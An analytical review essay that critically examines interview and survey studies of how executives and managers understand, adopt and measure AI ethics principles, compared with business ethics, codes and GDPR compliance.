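The first of Agbese and colleagues' five findings is that managers have a "fragmented understanding" of ethical requirements. Some of what interviewees said resembled business ethics or ordinary morality. Interviewee 4, the chief executive of an IT services company, said "I do not have any strict principle" for AI ethics and did not claim much knowledge specific to AI. But he or she added, "I always try to operate within the moral principle that we have."

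The researchers quote only this answer in support of the business ethics reading, and they do not say how many others answered similarly. It is also unclear whether "the moral principle that we have" belongs to the company or to people in general. The 2023 interviews therefore add little visible support to the claim that executives rely on business ethics.

Other interviewees gave quite different answers. Interviewee 1 compared AI ethics to the familiar "non-functional" requirements of software, such as reliability, which concern how well a system works. Interviewee 10 called AI ethics one of the "ilities", engineers' slang for qualities like reliability and usability. Interviewee 5 talked about following the GDPR, interviewee 9 about ethical risks, and interviewee 3 about companies' existing governance structures.

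Business ethics is one of five ways in which these executives understood the subject. The engineering view also appears outside Finland. In the study by Rothenberger and colleagues, some participants, mostly engineers, thought that AI needed no ethics beyond compliance with existing engineering guidelines. People who hold that view may be relying on written standards, which doesn't fit the idea that executives are guided by unwritten values.

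Ethical requirements had technical and legal value for the managers but no financial value. Interviewee 2, a consultant, said that customers who do not demand strong ethical consideration will not pay for it, and "then I am not ready to build it". The managers in the 2021 study also said that no customer had yet asked them for an ethical certificate or an explanation. Because the two studies agree, weak customer demand is one of their better supported points, though both relied on what suppliers said about their customers.

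The researchers then identify profitability, market demand and risk as factors that could give ethical requirements more value. Interviewee 1 named finance and the product road map as the two main considerations in decisions, and admitted that ethical concerns were not among them but added that "maybe they should be". The same interviewee thought a company could use AI ethics to distinguish itself from its rivals, as green energy companies distinguish themselves from coal companies. This would work only if customers cared about ethics, and interviewee 2 had seen little sign that they did. Agbese and colleagues warn that executives who see AI ethics mainly as a source of profit may be far from understanding its effect on society.

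In practice, the managers treated ethical requirements as legal requirements. Of the seven EU requirements, only privacy and data governance had a clear place in their work, and that was because of the GDPR. Interviewee 8 called the regulation "almost like an everyday thing for us". Interviewee 6 said a big company that did not follow the rules could not exist in a democratic world. Interviewee 1 disliked government intervention and thought consumers held the ultimate power.

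The remarks about the GDPR are the closest either study comes to showing whether putting rules in writing works. One interviewee said their company always considers the regulation when it chooses technology, plans strategy or develops certain features. No one in either study described using company values as regularly. But the threat of fines may matter more than the text. Agbese and colleagues cite earlier research in which smaller firms struggled with the GDPR and complied only because of the stiff penalties, so an AI guideline without penalties might have much less effect.

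Both studies were also done before the EU AI Act began to apply, so they cannot show how executives respond to a binding law written for AI. Later interviewers could start from that law, as McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) did when they interviewed fifteen industry professionals about assessing AI systems.

In their last finding, Agbese and colleagues propose that companies could treat AI ethics as a matter of risk and sustainability and handle it with management tools they already have. Interviewee 10 wanted checklists attached to the frameworks that companies use for business, compliance and market risks. The researchers developed the idea into a management framework, the ethical requirements stack, but did not test it in a company.

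Interviewee 4 also favored risk management, and said of the principles that "they are nothing new, they are already there". This executive saw the task as highlighting different aspects of them. That complicates the claim, because the interviewee who best illustrates reliance on general morality did not think AI principles went beyond what companies already had. Interviewee 4 claimed no extensive knowledge of AI ethics and may have been wrong about this. Still, the executives' own views do not support every part of the claim.

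### Two quotations with two speakers

Two quotations in the 2023 paper appear under different interviewee numbers in different places. A statement that decision makers should consider all the ethical risks of their actions is attributed to interviewee 9 in the discussion of how managers understand ethics, and to interviewee 4 in the discussion of how to raise the value of ethics. A statement that "the guideline is GDPR", and that this makes it part of the everyday job, is attributed first to interviewee 6 and later, in a longer version, to interviewee 4. Both the published paper and the preprint by Agbese and colleagues contain these duplicates.

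These are probably editing mistakes. They don't undermine the finding that somebody held each view, but they make it look as if more people did. They also make interviewee 4's position unclear. Interviewee 4 is the paper's main example of an executive guided by general morality, but if the GDPR remark is theirs, they also consult a written law when making technology decisions. If interviewee 6 made the remark, the paper offers no evidence that interviewee 4 does this.

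The quotations are also unevenly distributed. Interviewees 1 and 4 account for ten of the 22, counting duplicates each time they appear, and interviewee 7 is not quoted. Some unevenness is normal in an interview study, but with only ten interviewees and no figures for how many held each view, it is hard to tell whether a quoted opinion was common or just well expressed.

The paper also makes a smaller error in its discussion section, where it attributes the "defeat device" scandal to Volvo instead of Volkswagen, as the title of the work cited there makes clear. The error does not affect the interviews, but together with the duplicated quotations it is a reason to check the paper's account of other sources against the originals.

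### How the claim changed between 2021 and 2023

That check matters most for the sentences about business ethics, which Agbese and colleagues credit to Baker-Brunnbauer. The table compares those sentences with Baker-Brunnbauer's 2021 study.

| Restatement by Agbese and colleagues | What Baker-Brunnbauer reported or argued |
|---|---|
| Executives have some general understanding of ethical requirements | Managers defined morals much as the literature does, but some had trouble separating morals from ethics |
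| Their knowledge comes from business ethics | AI ethics, data ethics and company values overlapped in the managers' answers |
| Companies usually implement business ethics implicitly | Company principles were often unwritten, though some companies had a document of values |
| AI ethics principles go beyond business ethics | AI systems *can* require principles that company values do not include |
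| AI ethics principles need explicit representation for proper implementation | Employees may not know unwritten principles or may understand them differently |

Most of the restatement has some basis in the source, but it is broader and more strongly worded. The 2021 study is mainly about company values, which are not quite the same as business ethics. A company may list innovation and customer focus among its values, though neither is a moral standard, and may leave out honesty because everyone takes it for granted. A manager who consults these values could therefore be using only part of business ethics, or something else.

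The statement that AI principles go beyond business ethics is also broader than its source. Baker-Brunnbauer says only that AI systems can require further principles, which could be true of a hiring system but not of software that predicts when a pump will need repair. Testing the general statement would require comparing the text of AI principles with the companies' values, and Baker-Brunnbauer did not do this.

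Baker-Brunnbauer favors written AI guidelines, but the study did not compare companies with and without them or measure outcomes such as customer complaints. The statement that explicit representation is "needed for proper implementation" is therefore an argument, although the citation after it can make it look like a research finding.

The 2023 interviews do not fill the gap. Agbese and colleagues asked managers what they understood and did, but did not check the results in the managers' products. Agbese and colleagues also suggest that managers may equate ethical requirements with business ethics because of the accountability requirement in the EU guidelines. This seems unlikely for someone like interviewee 4, who claimed little knowledge of AI ethics, and is hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that most managers did not know about the Commission's work. A simpler explanation is that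 people answer unfamiliar questions about ethics with the ethics they already know.

### Later versions of the claim

The claim has since appeared in other publications, which could give the impression that the evidence has grown. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Baker-Brunnbauer, 2023) is best read as a longer account of the 2021 study, not as a second, independent one, because it has the same main question, divided into five sub-questions on the same subjects, and also relies on expert interviews. It adds a management framework built on the findings.

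According to the book, its author, Baker-Brunnbauer, is a consultant who advises companies on business models, innovation and digital transformation. Two decades in industry probably helped Baker-Brunnbauer understand the managers' situation. But a consultant with a framework to offer has an interest in concluding that companies need guidance, which is another reason to want a comparison of outcomes.

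Chen and Chen repeated the claim in stronger terms in *Managerial Cognition of AI Ethics and Corporate AI Strategy Implementation* (2026). They say that most senior executives come from fields such as strategy, finance and marketing and tend to see ethical issues in terms of "business morality". They add that managers need greater ethical awareness where AI ethics goes beyond conventional business ethics. They cite only Baker-Brunnbauer's 2021 study for this passage.

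A sample of nine managers, mostly from AI companies, cannot support a claim about most senior executives. The 2021 study does not report that its interviewees had backgrounds in finance or marketing. Chen and Chen's wording is closer to that of Agbese and colleagues, whom they do not cite, than to that of the 2021 study.

The proposed remedy has also changed. The 2023 paper calls for explicit representation, while Chen and Chen first ask for better-informed managers and then propose an ethics committee and an assessment tool. Both remedies could be sensible, but a company might train its managers without writing down any AI requirements.

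Chen and Chen propose a way to score managers on their knowledge of AI, their ethical judgment and their willingness to support oversight. Researchers could use these scores to check whether managers who know more about AI ethics run their projects differently. Chen and Chen did not try the method on any managers, and they collected no new data on what executives rely on.

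## Wider interview studies of executives and staff

Most of the managers in the 2021 study worked for companies without an AI ethics guideline, so they could say little about what changes when a company adopts one. Later researchers interviewed people whose companies had adopted one. *Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles* (Kelley, 2022) makes the closest comparison between business codes and AI principles, based on 49 interviews at 24 financial organizations. The interviewees worked in 11 countries and ranged from junior data scientists to chief analytics officers.

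Kelley chose finance because it was one of the few industries to have widely adopted AI principles, and because heavy regulation made the principles more likely to take hold. This makes finance a favorable case, so any difficulty found there will probably be at least as bad in a less regulated industry, and something that works in a large bank may not work in a small software firm.

Kelley found interviewees by searching online for organizations with AI principles, contacting the people who led AI ethics there and asking them to suggest others. About 35% of those she contacted agreed to take part. Nearly half of the 49 interviewees were in Canada and nine were in Singapore. The interviews took place between December 2019 and July 2020, before generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had reached most offices.

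### Eleven components

Kelley treats AI principles as a variant of the business code. Unlike a business code, they address only the people who work with AI, and a company can adopt ones written by another organization. Five of the banks in the study had adopted the principles of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator.

Earlier research had identified seven components that help employees adopt a business code. Kelley asked about each in relation to AI principles, then asked open questions about what else had helped or hindered adoption. The answers to the open questions yielded four more components.

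| Component | Known from business codes? | What interviewees reported about AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Yes | 27 of the 49 stressed clear, relevant wording |
| Management support | Yes | About 60% mentioned the support of direct managers |
| Training | Yes | Two-thirds of the organizations offered it |
| Ethics office or officer | Yes | About three-quarters described a committee or panel; the rest named one person |
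| Reporting mechanism | Yes | Just under half had worked AI ethics into a standard procedure |
| Enforcement | Yes | About a quarter of the organizations used audits |
| Measurement | Yes | Eight people had it or were interested in it |
| Technical processes | No | Just over half had, or were developing, aids such as checklists and impact assessments |
| Technical infrastructure | No | A quarter of the organizations had a complete inventory of their AI projects |
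| Organizational structure | No | About half worked in centralized AI teams and found that this helped |
| Interdisciplinary approach | No | Almost 80% stressed the value of outside experts |

Kelley classed a topic as important if more than half of the participants discussed it, and as potentially important if 15% to 50% did. These labels reflect how often a topic came up, which is a poor guide to its effect. For example, the study lists employee sign-off on the AI principles as potentially important, yet 30 of the 49 participants said it was too early to require it or that it was not a priority. Measurement was discussed by eight participants, just above the 15% threshold.

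The figures for the two groups of components are not really comparable either, because Kelley brought up the first seven, while participants raised the other four themselves. About half of the participants mentioned an inventory of AI projects unprompted, which is probably more informative than 60% agreeing that managers matter.

Kelley told the Smith School of Business that the four new components were "really surprising". They mostly concern whether an organization can follow its own principles. An employee can obey a rule against bribery on the day she reads it, but a data scientist cannot obey a rule against biased models if the bank has lost track of its models, or if nobody can connect to the system that holds the data needed for a test. One British executive said that the company's data was "not even that well managed and organized", which made it hard to discuss whether its use was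 ethical. A manager in Singapore belonged to the bank's biggest data science team, which could set guidelines for smaller teams but not enforce them, and called this arrangement "the biggest ethics risk".

A bank would need an inventory and usable data to enforce any rule about its models, even a purely financial one. The four components therefore don't show that AI principles contain new moral ideas. They do suggest that AI principles take more engineering and coordination to carry out than a business code.

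### Where existing ethics machinery did not fit

Large financial companies already have ethics offices, hotlines and penalties for breaking the business code, but no participant in Kelley's study said that the existing ethics office ran the AI principles. The organizations had given the job to people who knew AI, such as a head of analytics or a new AI ethics panel. AI ethics specialists also usually led the in-person training on AI principles, whereas employees tend to prefer a direct manager to train them on a business code. Kelley's method may somewhat exaggerate the separation between AI ethics and business ethics. She found her interviewees through people who held specialist AI ethics roles, so her study was less likely to include companies whose existing ethics office had taken on AI.

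Almost all participants would report a malicious breach to the company's whistleblower line. But they knew of no formal channel for reporting accidental breaches, and they doubted that the whistleblower line would work. One Canadian executive explained that "fairness is such a hard concept to grasp". A British executive said that the bank had channels for reporting bribery and money laundering but none for AI ethics.

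Suppose a data scientist notices that a loan model approves fewer applicants from one district. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, and the data scientist may not know whether the gap is unfair or reflects repayment rates there. A hotline is a poor place to raise this doubt because there is no culprit to report. Participants said they would instead go to someone senior, for example in compliance and model risk management, or to the chief privacy officer. One pointed out that junior employees might not be comfortable doing that.

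Participants also distinguished malicious from accidental breaches when discussing penalties. About two-thirds thought the business code's penalties could apply to malicious breaches of the AI principles. At one bank in Singapore, employees who break its principles collect conduct points that can reduce their bonus or block a promotion. Around half of the participants expected an accidental breach to lead to an investigation but no direct penalty. That seems sensible, since people who fear punishment for mistakes tend to hide them. But it also means that the business code's main deterrent does not apply to accidental breaches, which are probably the more common kind of AI failure.

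No participant knew of an incentive specific to AI. Some in Canada, Singapore and Europe thought rewards for ethical conduct were unnecessary, while a South African executive described a yearly competition with a cash prize for reporting fraud. Stanford HAI (2023), an AI institute, interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners at technology companies and found that the companies' metrics discouraged work on ethics and fairness, that frequent reorganizations disrupted it, and that the people who championed it lacked institutional support.

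Only three of Kelley's participants, each at a different firm, said that their organization measured adherence to its AI principles. An executive in Singapore described quarterly counts of people trained and AI projects put through a self-assessment, along with the resulting decisions. A Canadian manager's organization counted the people it had trained and certified. A bank could use such figures to check whether employees complete the procedures, but not whether applicants get fairer decisions.

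Businesses have long had to deal with accidental harm, usually outside the ethics office. Factories have quality inspectors, and banks have specialists who check whether credit models predict what they should. The poor fit Kelley found may therefore come more from the design of ethics offices, which deal mainly with misconduct, than from anything new about AI.

One finding more directly supports the case for explicit representation. Participants expected senior managers to know the AI principles and talk about them, but not to lead by example, because they often don't work with AI themselves. A chief executive can show employees honesty by admitting a mistake in a meeting, but few employees will ever see one test a model for bias. If leading by example matters less for AI, a company that relies on implicit ethics loses one of its main ways of passing on standards.

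Kelley concludes that organizations should not treat AI principles as business codes without adjusting for the differences. The interviews support this. The adjustment need not require entirely new processes, since the participants who mentioned checklists and similar aids all thought their organization could adapt existing ones.

### What executives turn to

None of the later studies asked executives directly whether they rely on business ethics, but the answers give some indication. A bank executive in Singapore told Kelley that the bank's company-wide risk management framework was perhaps its most important procedure for AI ethics. Just over 60% of Kelley's participants worked in organizations that ran AI ethics and data ethics as a single program. These organizations had combined the two deliberately, whereas the managers interviewed in 2021 had apparently done so without much thought.

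Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, interviewed 15 people responsible for AI, security, data, risk or strategy. The interviewees worked in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Switzerland, mostly for banks, insurers and pension funds. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes, half of which covered non-technical obstacles to responsible AI and ways to overcome them.

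Three of the 15 said their organization used the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other 12 followed frameworks that their organizations had developed in-house, drawing on sources such as the GDPR, the EU AI Act and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An insurance executive described one of these as "rooted in our own risk framework, security framework and financial framework". Managers at a stock exchange were still debating whether to have a separate AI framework or strengthen their existing controls.

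These answers suggest that executives, at least in European finance, depend largely on written rules about risk, security and privacy, which fits poorly with the idea that they depend on unwritten business ethics. Such rules are neither a business code nor a set of AI principles, and the original claim does not clearly account for them.

Two of the organizations applied general ethics to AI by basing their AI practices on corporate digital responsibility. This is a set of voluntary values and norms for a company's use of data and technology, and it draws on business ethics. The strategy officer of a German ethical bank said the approach had helped to spot unintended effects of AI, such as staff cuts. But examining every AI principle this way took a lot of time and could slow innovation.

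Skouloudis and Venkatraman conclude that practitioners of corporate digital responsibility take a more human-centered approach to AI. But only three of the 15 interviewees had experience with corporate digital responsibility, and an ethical bank might well have worried about job losses even without it. The researchers also match each obstacle with a remedy, such as a named owner for every model. Some remedies come from the interviewees and others are the researchers' synthesis of related remarks, but the researchers don't say which are which.

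Outside finance, *Strategic leadership at high altitude* (Bevilacqua, Ferraris and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 senior executives how AI changes the skills that top managers need. All worked for companies with at least 250 employees in the automotive, consumer goods, engineering, logistics or telecommunications industries. The five questions in the interview guide covered the company's use of AI, AI's effects on the industry and on leadership, and the technical and soft skills that leaders need, but none mentioned ethics.

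The interview guide did not ask about ethics, but the researchers still identified "ethics risk management" as one of the four skills, by which they mean building responsibility, fairness and transparency in the use of algorithms into how a company is run. The executives' remarks are therefore better evidence of what is on their minds than a ranking of principles from a list would be. The interviews were flexible, however, so an interviewer may have prompted some of the remarks. The researchers quote seven of the 23 interviewees in their findings on ethics but do not report how many raised the subject.

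Those seven talked about biased data, privacy and accountability for AI decisions, and none of them mentioned a business code. An engineering executive warned that "if the data is flawed, the AI will reinforce those biases". This language is close to that of AI principles, which suggests that some executives now think about problems specific to AI. Their reasons were still often commercial. An automotive executive called a responsible AI culture "a strategic imperative tied to trust, reputation, and long-term viability".

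Many of the companies were also setting up AI ethics committees to review systems before release and update company guidelines. According to Bevilacqua and colleagues, companies that give the committee a formal veto report more internal trust and are better prepared for regulation. The researchers give no figures, and companies that already take ethics seriously may be more willing to grant a veto.

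### Whether leaders know the principles

The people in the two finance studies knew far more about AI principles than the managers interviewed in 2021, but the researchers had chosen them partly for that reason. Kelley started from organizations with AI principles, and Skouloudis and Venkatraman accepted only people with a comprehensive understanding of responsible AI. These studies show that well-informed leaders exist but don't measure how common they are.

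Staff may also know that principles exist without understanding them. One of Kelley's executives in Singapore said that even junior business staff knew of the principles, "even though they don't always know what those things mean". A British manager suspected that people had read them mainly to look good. Fairness caused particular trouble. A data officer at an insurer told Skouloudis and Venkatraman that fairness was far harder to explain than data governance, and an AI governance officer at an investment bank called it subjective and dependent on context. Both had "comprehensive" knowledge of the subject, so their difficulty probably lies in the concept itself, as it did for the bank choosing between two measures of fairness.

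Employees in general know much less. The Institute of Business Ethics' *An Ethical Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. It found that 71% were aware of general standards of ethical conduct, but only 30% were aware of AI ethics guidelines or standards in their organization. Part of the gap may be because some organizations have no AI guidelines.

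This lack of awareness matters more now than when Kelley did her interviews. AI principles were then meant for a small group of specialists, and about a third of her participants doubted that all employees who worked with AI needed to receive them. One manager in Singapore preferred to let data scientists look for patterns freely and decide afterward what was safe to release. Generative AI has since made ordinary employees into AI users, and interviewees in the 2025 finance study worried that employees would put confidential information into outside tools or use unapproved ones. As the audience for AI principles grows toward the whole workforce, one of their main differences from a business code shrinks.

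Leaders can also know the principles well without knowing what their employees do. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) gives more detail on the interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles. The interviewers asked how the leaders' organizations were helping people to use generative AI effectively and responsibly. Some leaders recognized that their organizations had no clear way to verify how individuals were using it. Kelley found the same gap in measurement six years earlier, when there were far fewer users to track.

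### Whether knowing the principles changes decisions

The studies agree more closely on this question. For *Bridging the gap*, Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues (2025) first interviewed managers and executives about the role of ethical principles in AI. They found that people discussed the principles but did not always take them into account, and that companies had put them into practice less widely than one might expect.

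Their second study, a survey of AI developers, linked the development of ethical AI programs to developers' attitudes toward technology, their confidence that they can do what is needed (self-efficacy) and their beliefs about what people who matter to them expect (subjective norms). Harrison and colleagues conclude that managers should lead by translating principles into rules for developers.

Rules may well help, since a developer who knows exactly which test to run will probably feel more capable of running it. But none of the three factors is a written rule, and subjective norms are much closer to implicit ethics. The survey's findings therefore fit a company that relies on culture at least as well as one that relies on rules, and the recommendation goes somewhat beyond them.

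The leaders interviewed by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon had a similar complaint about principles that remain general. Many said that their organizations put too little emphasis on training people to think critically about what AI produces. Some described a pattern in which adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. The researchers identified three tensions that organizations have to balance:

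- enabling people to use AI and controlling how they use it
- approving the technology and holding people accountable for it
- efficiency and culture

The researchers hope people will check AI output for accuracy before acting on it, think critically about what they put into the tools and what comes out, and speak up when something feels wrong. These are ordinary habits that a careful accountant would recognize. For employees who use AI without building it, general professional standards may cover much of what the principles require, as long as people know how the tools tend to fail.

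Skouloudis and Venkatraman found that a lack of knowledge was often not the problem. A data and sustainability officer at a French insurer said that most people already knew why responsible AI mattered, but the hard part was "getting people to care to do the right thing". Accountability was another weak point. Seven of the 15 used words such as "tricky", "hardest" or "biggest risk" when they discussed it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* also calls accountability the most stubborn challenge, because few of the companies that publish AI principles define who must build them into daily work.

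Competing aims were also an obstacle. Five of the 15 put innovation first and the others put governance first. One Dutch fintech company gave everyone access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and managers received notifications to encourage their teams to use it if use was low. A British institution took 12 months to introduce the same tool after deciding to adopt it. At a Dutch pension fund, developers asked for real data to try out AI under the company's new framework, but the privacy officer refused. They had to use dummy data, which gave such different results that the trial was of little use. In that case a written rule did change what the company did, though it was a rule about privacy.

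The clearest influence on the three Dutch interviewees was a scandal they all mentioned, in which a government system wrongly marked innocent people as likely benefit fraudsters. The pension fund now keeps AI out of systems that make decisions, and its interviewee said that the government's failure had "ruined people's lives". Most AI guidelines would have warned against such a system, but these executives remembered the harm it did. An executive with no AI principles could draw the same lesson.

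A few decisions in Kelley's interviews suggest that executives do apply AI ethics principles. One South African company asked job candidates to build a model and then say whether it discriminated by age or gender. A general commitment to honesty seems unlikely to have produced such a specific change in hiring. But the executive who described it did not say that it came from the written principles, and a data scientist who cared about bias could have proposed it without them.

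The more recent *AI Governance in Financial Services*, by the arbitration organization AAA-ICDR, draws on a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders in the United States and Canada. It concludes that even in financial services, the hardest part of governing AI is making policies work in practice.

### What interviews cannot show

Kelley's interview guide included a question about whether the AI principles had reduced unethical uses of AI and changed people's behavior. The published study reports which components people considered important but does not tally the answers to that question. It leaves the question "are AI principles effective?" to future research.

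More interviews of the same kind would not settle the question, because Kelley looked for organizations with AI principles and so had no group without them for comparison. A researcher could compare the 16 or so organizations that offered training with the other eight, but would need a measure of results, such as the number of biased models found in an outside test.

Percentages of interviewees are also easy to misread. Kelley interviewed about two people per organization, so an ethics panel that both described would be counted twice. None of the larger samples was random, and neither were the earlier samples of nine and ten executives.

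Interviewees also have reasons to describe their companies favorably. Some of Kelley's participants had helped to write or introduce the principles they were discussing, and her analysis assumed that what they said was accurate. She acknowledges that people may have given answers that made them look good, and calls for direct evidence of behavior. Bevilacqua and colleagues checked their interviews against company documents and websites. This can confirm that a committee exists, but a company's website is also a likely place for ethics washing.

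Accidental failures matter most for deciding whether AI needs its own rules, because Kelley found that the hotline and the penalties suited them worst. They are also the hardest to study through interviews, since interviewees can only describe failures that somebody noticed. If a bank's model has been turning away good borrowers for two years and nobody has tested it, no interview will reveal the problem.

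## Surveys of managers and executives

Managers doubted the value of more formal ethics well before companies had AI principles. *Institutionalization of Ethics* (Jose and Thibodeaux, 1999) surveyed 86 corporate-level marketing and human resource managers at American multinationals by mail. The managers thought ethics was good for the bottom line but saw no need to make it more formal. They judged implicit forms, such as leadership and corporate culture, more effective than explicit ones, such as ethics committees and newsletters.

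Multinationals have many teams and staff from many countries, so unwritten values should work worst there. Yet these managers preferred leadership and culture to formal programs, which complicates the case for explicit representation. If they were right and the same is true of AI, a company might do more good by choosing its managers carefully than by writing down AI requirements.

But managers may be wrong about what works. A marketing manager who believes her example keeps her staff honest will seldom hear about the times it didn't. Managers also had some reason to prefer leadership to ethics committees, because they supply much of that leadership themselves and the committees may check up on them. To measure effectiveness, a researcher would have to count something like misconduct or complaints under each arrangement.

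The managers' answer also concerned *additional* formality. Most US companies had adopted business codes by the mid-1990s, so the managers may have been content with the documents they had. A newsletter is also a weak example of explicit ethics because it sets no standard that anyone can fail. A stronger example is a bias test for a lending model, with a threshold the model must meet and someone responsible for the test.

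### Managers on AI development teams

More recent surveys cover AI directly. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two-thirds came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest from social media and online forums. The sample included 76 managers, from project managers to chief executives. The results below come from the 62 managers who had experience developing AI.

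The managers rated themselves more familiar with AI ethics principles than people in any other role did, but the differences between roles were not statistically significant and accounted for only about 3% of the variation in familiarity. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of a big change since 2021, when most of Baker-Brunnbauer's interviewees did not know that the European Commission was working on guidelines.

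"Familiar" also included people who were only "somewhat" familiar. By that broad definition, 92% of all participants with development experience were familiar with the principle of data protection and privacy, and 76% with the least familiar one, democracy and the rule of law. Only about 60% were familiar with any given law or framework, such as the EU AI Act. A manager could truthfully claim to know "fairness and justice" or "accountability and responsibility" from business ethics without having read any AI guidelines, so the lower figure for laws and frameworks is probably a better guide to how many people know the AI documents.

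When Baldwin and colleagues asked what companies did to promote AI ethics, 36 of 60 managers said their company had guidelines for developing and deploying AI, and 36 said it trained employees. Slightly fewer reported an ethics committee (33) or regular audits (31). Of 61 managers, 35 thought their products integrated AI ethics principles extremely or moderately effectively, and eight called the integration ineffective. Managers who knew the principles better tended to give higher ratings, but the link was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Both knowledge and effectiveness were self-reported.

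When asked who was responsible for following the principles, 39 of the 61 named the development team and 39 named upper management. They could choose more than one answer, so many companies may have assigned responsibility to both, or to nobody in particular.

Some written comments fit the argument for explicit representation well. One manager said that the company builds what its client requires and "we cannot control the end usage", which is the same problem the component supplier has. Another manager, whose company had fewer than five workers, found it easy to keep everyone up to date. Written requirements probably matter more to the first company than to the second.

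Thirty-four requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do, answered separate questions about their own work. Nineteen said they always or often included AI ethics principles in their documentation, and eight said they rarely or never did. Twenty thought ethics requirements improved a project's results, and ten thought they hindered them. These answers are more useful than general ratings of effectiveness because they concern a particular document that somebody could check.

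People who knew more about AI laws and frameworks also said they considered ethics more often, but years of experience made no clear difference. Baldwin and colleagues infer that this knowledge "drives ethical practice". That may be true, but people who already care about ethics are also more likely to read about AI laws. Like Harrison's survey of developers, this one cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

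### Product managers and generative AI

Product managers decide what a team works on and when, so they would often have to turn a company's AI principles into tasks. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Google funded the research. Only about half of those surveyed described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing.

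The survey asked whether the participant's organization had responsible AI principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives to use it responsibly, or leaders who had expressed a commitment to responsible AI. It also asked which of eight practices the participant followed. All eight were more common among participants who reported committed leaders, principles or a policy, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry. The table shows the weakest and strongest links as odds ratios.

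| What the organization had | Weakest link | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|
| Committed leadership | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking responsible AI training) |
| Generative AI policy | 2.20 (auditing AI tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system fail) |

Smith and colleagues describe the largest figure as making a practice "up to fourteen times more likely", but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of people at companies without AI principles take responsible AI training, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 7.06, people at companies with principles would have odds of about 1.77, or a probability of 64%. They would be about three times as likely to take the training, even though the odds ratio is about seven.

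Even so, the links with principles and policies are at least as strong as those with leadership, contrary to what the managers surveyed in 1999 would have predicted. Part of the reason may be that people often learn about their company's principles in its training. Companies that publish principles also tend to take other steps at the same time, and leaders who have "expressed commitment" have already made their ethics partly explicit. The survey therefore supports a link between written principles and responsible practices, but it can't show which leads to the other.

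Incentives had a different pattern. They had no statistically significant link with protecting data privacy or documenting data and models, which one person can do cheaply. They were significantly linked with audits, bias tests and adversarial tests, which take money and other people's time. A written principle may be enough to make a product manager careful with customer data, but it won't give her the staff to run these tests.

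The interviews help explain this. The product managers interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that senior managers had set, than as gatekeepers who can stop a product, which is how other employees often see them. Peter (all names are pseudonyms) assumed that other teams had already dealt with responsibility: "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Jae pointed out that promotions depended on releasing products. Jill saw a "void" between companies' mission statements and what they do.

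Some interviewees wanted more leadership, and others wanted more written detail. Arjun said that "leaders set the tone" and that this frees employees to raise their worries. Jack wanted managers to tell employees that they would be measured on responsibility. Michael described a tool that is much more explicit and easier to check than a page of principles. Product managers use it to record every data request, along with the license terms and how the data was collected. An approved request gets a number that goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can look it up.

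About 77% of the survey's participants said that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use looks like, but 27% ticked "none" in the same list of challenges. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

### Spending on AI ethics and profit

The Finnish executives saw no financial value in ethical requirements, but the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*, published in October 2025 with the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, links spending on AI ethics to higher profit. It surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries. The researchers divided organizations into four groups by the share of their AI spending that went to AI ethics, which included training, tools, staff, consultants and research. The highest group, which spent 10% or more, reported 34% higher operating profit from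 AI in 2023 than the lowest, which spent 5% or less, and 30% higher on average over two years.

The 30% difference is smaller than it sounds. The researchers measured the percentage change in a business unit's operating profit that executives attributed to AI, and the scale on their chart ends at 9%. If the lowest group attributed a 6% rise in profit to AI, a figure 30% higher would be 7.8%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

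IBM also has an interest in the result. It sells AI software and consulting, and the publication opens with a list of those services. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the research, and the Tech Ethics Lab partly funded it. Evidence that AI ethics pays can help IBM sell governance products and help its ethics board defend a budget. This interest is a reason to look closely at what the figures can support, though it doesn't make them wrong.

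These survey results can't show that ethics spending caused the profit. Suppose companies with long experience of AI credit it with a 9% rise in profit and newcomers credit it with 5%, whatever they spend on ethics. If three-quarters of the highest-spending group are experienced and only a quarter of the lowest-spending group are, the groups' averages will be 8% and 6%. The high spenders would report a profit gain from AI a third larger even though ethics spending had no effect. The IBM Institute for Business Value itself says that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is.

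The causation could also be reversed, because a company that makes money from AI can afford an ethics team. An executive who approved the ethics budget may also be inclined to think well of the company's AI results.

Another problem with using a *share* of AI spending is that companies that spend the same amount on ethics can fall into different groups. If two companies each spend $1 million on AI ethics, one from an AI budget of $10 million and the other from a budget of $20 million, the first falls into the highest group and the second into the lowest. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that had to raise their ethics spending for an outside reason, such as a new law, with similar companies that did not.

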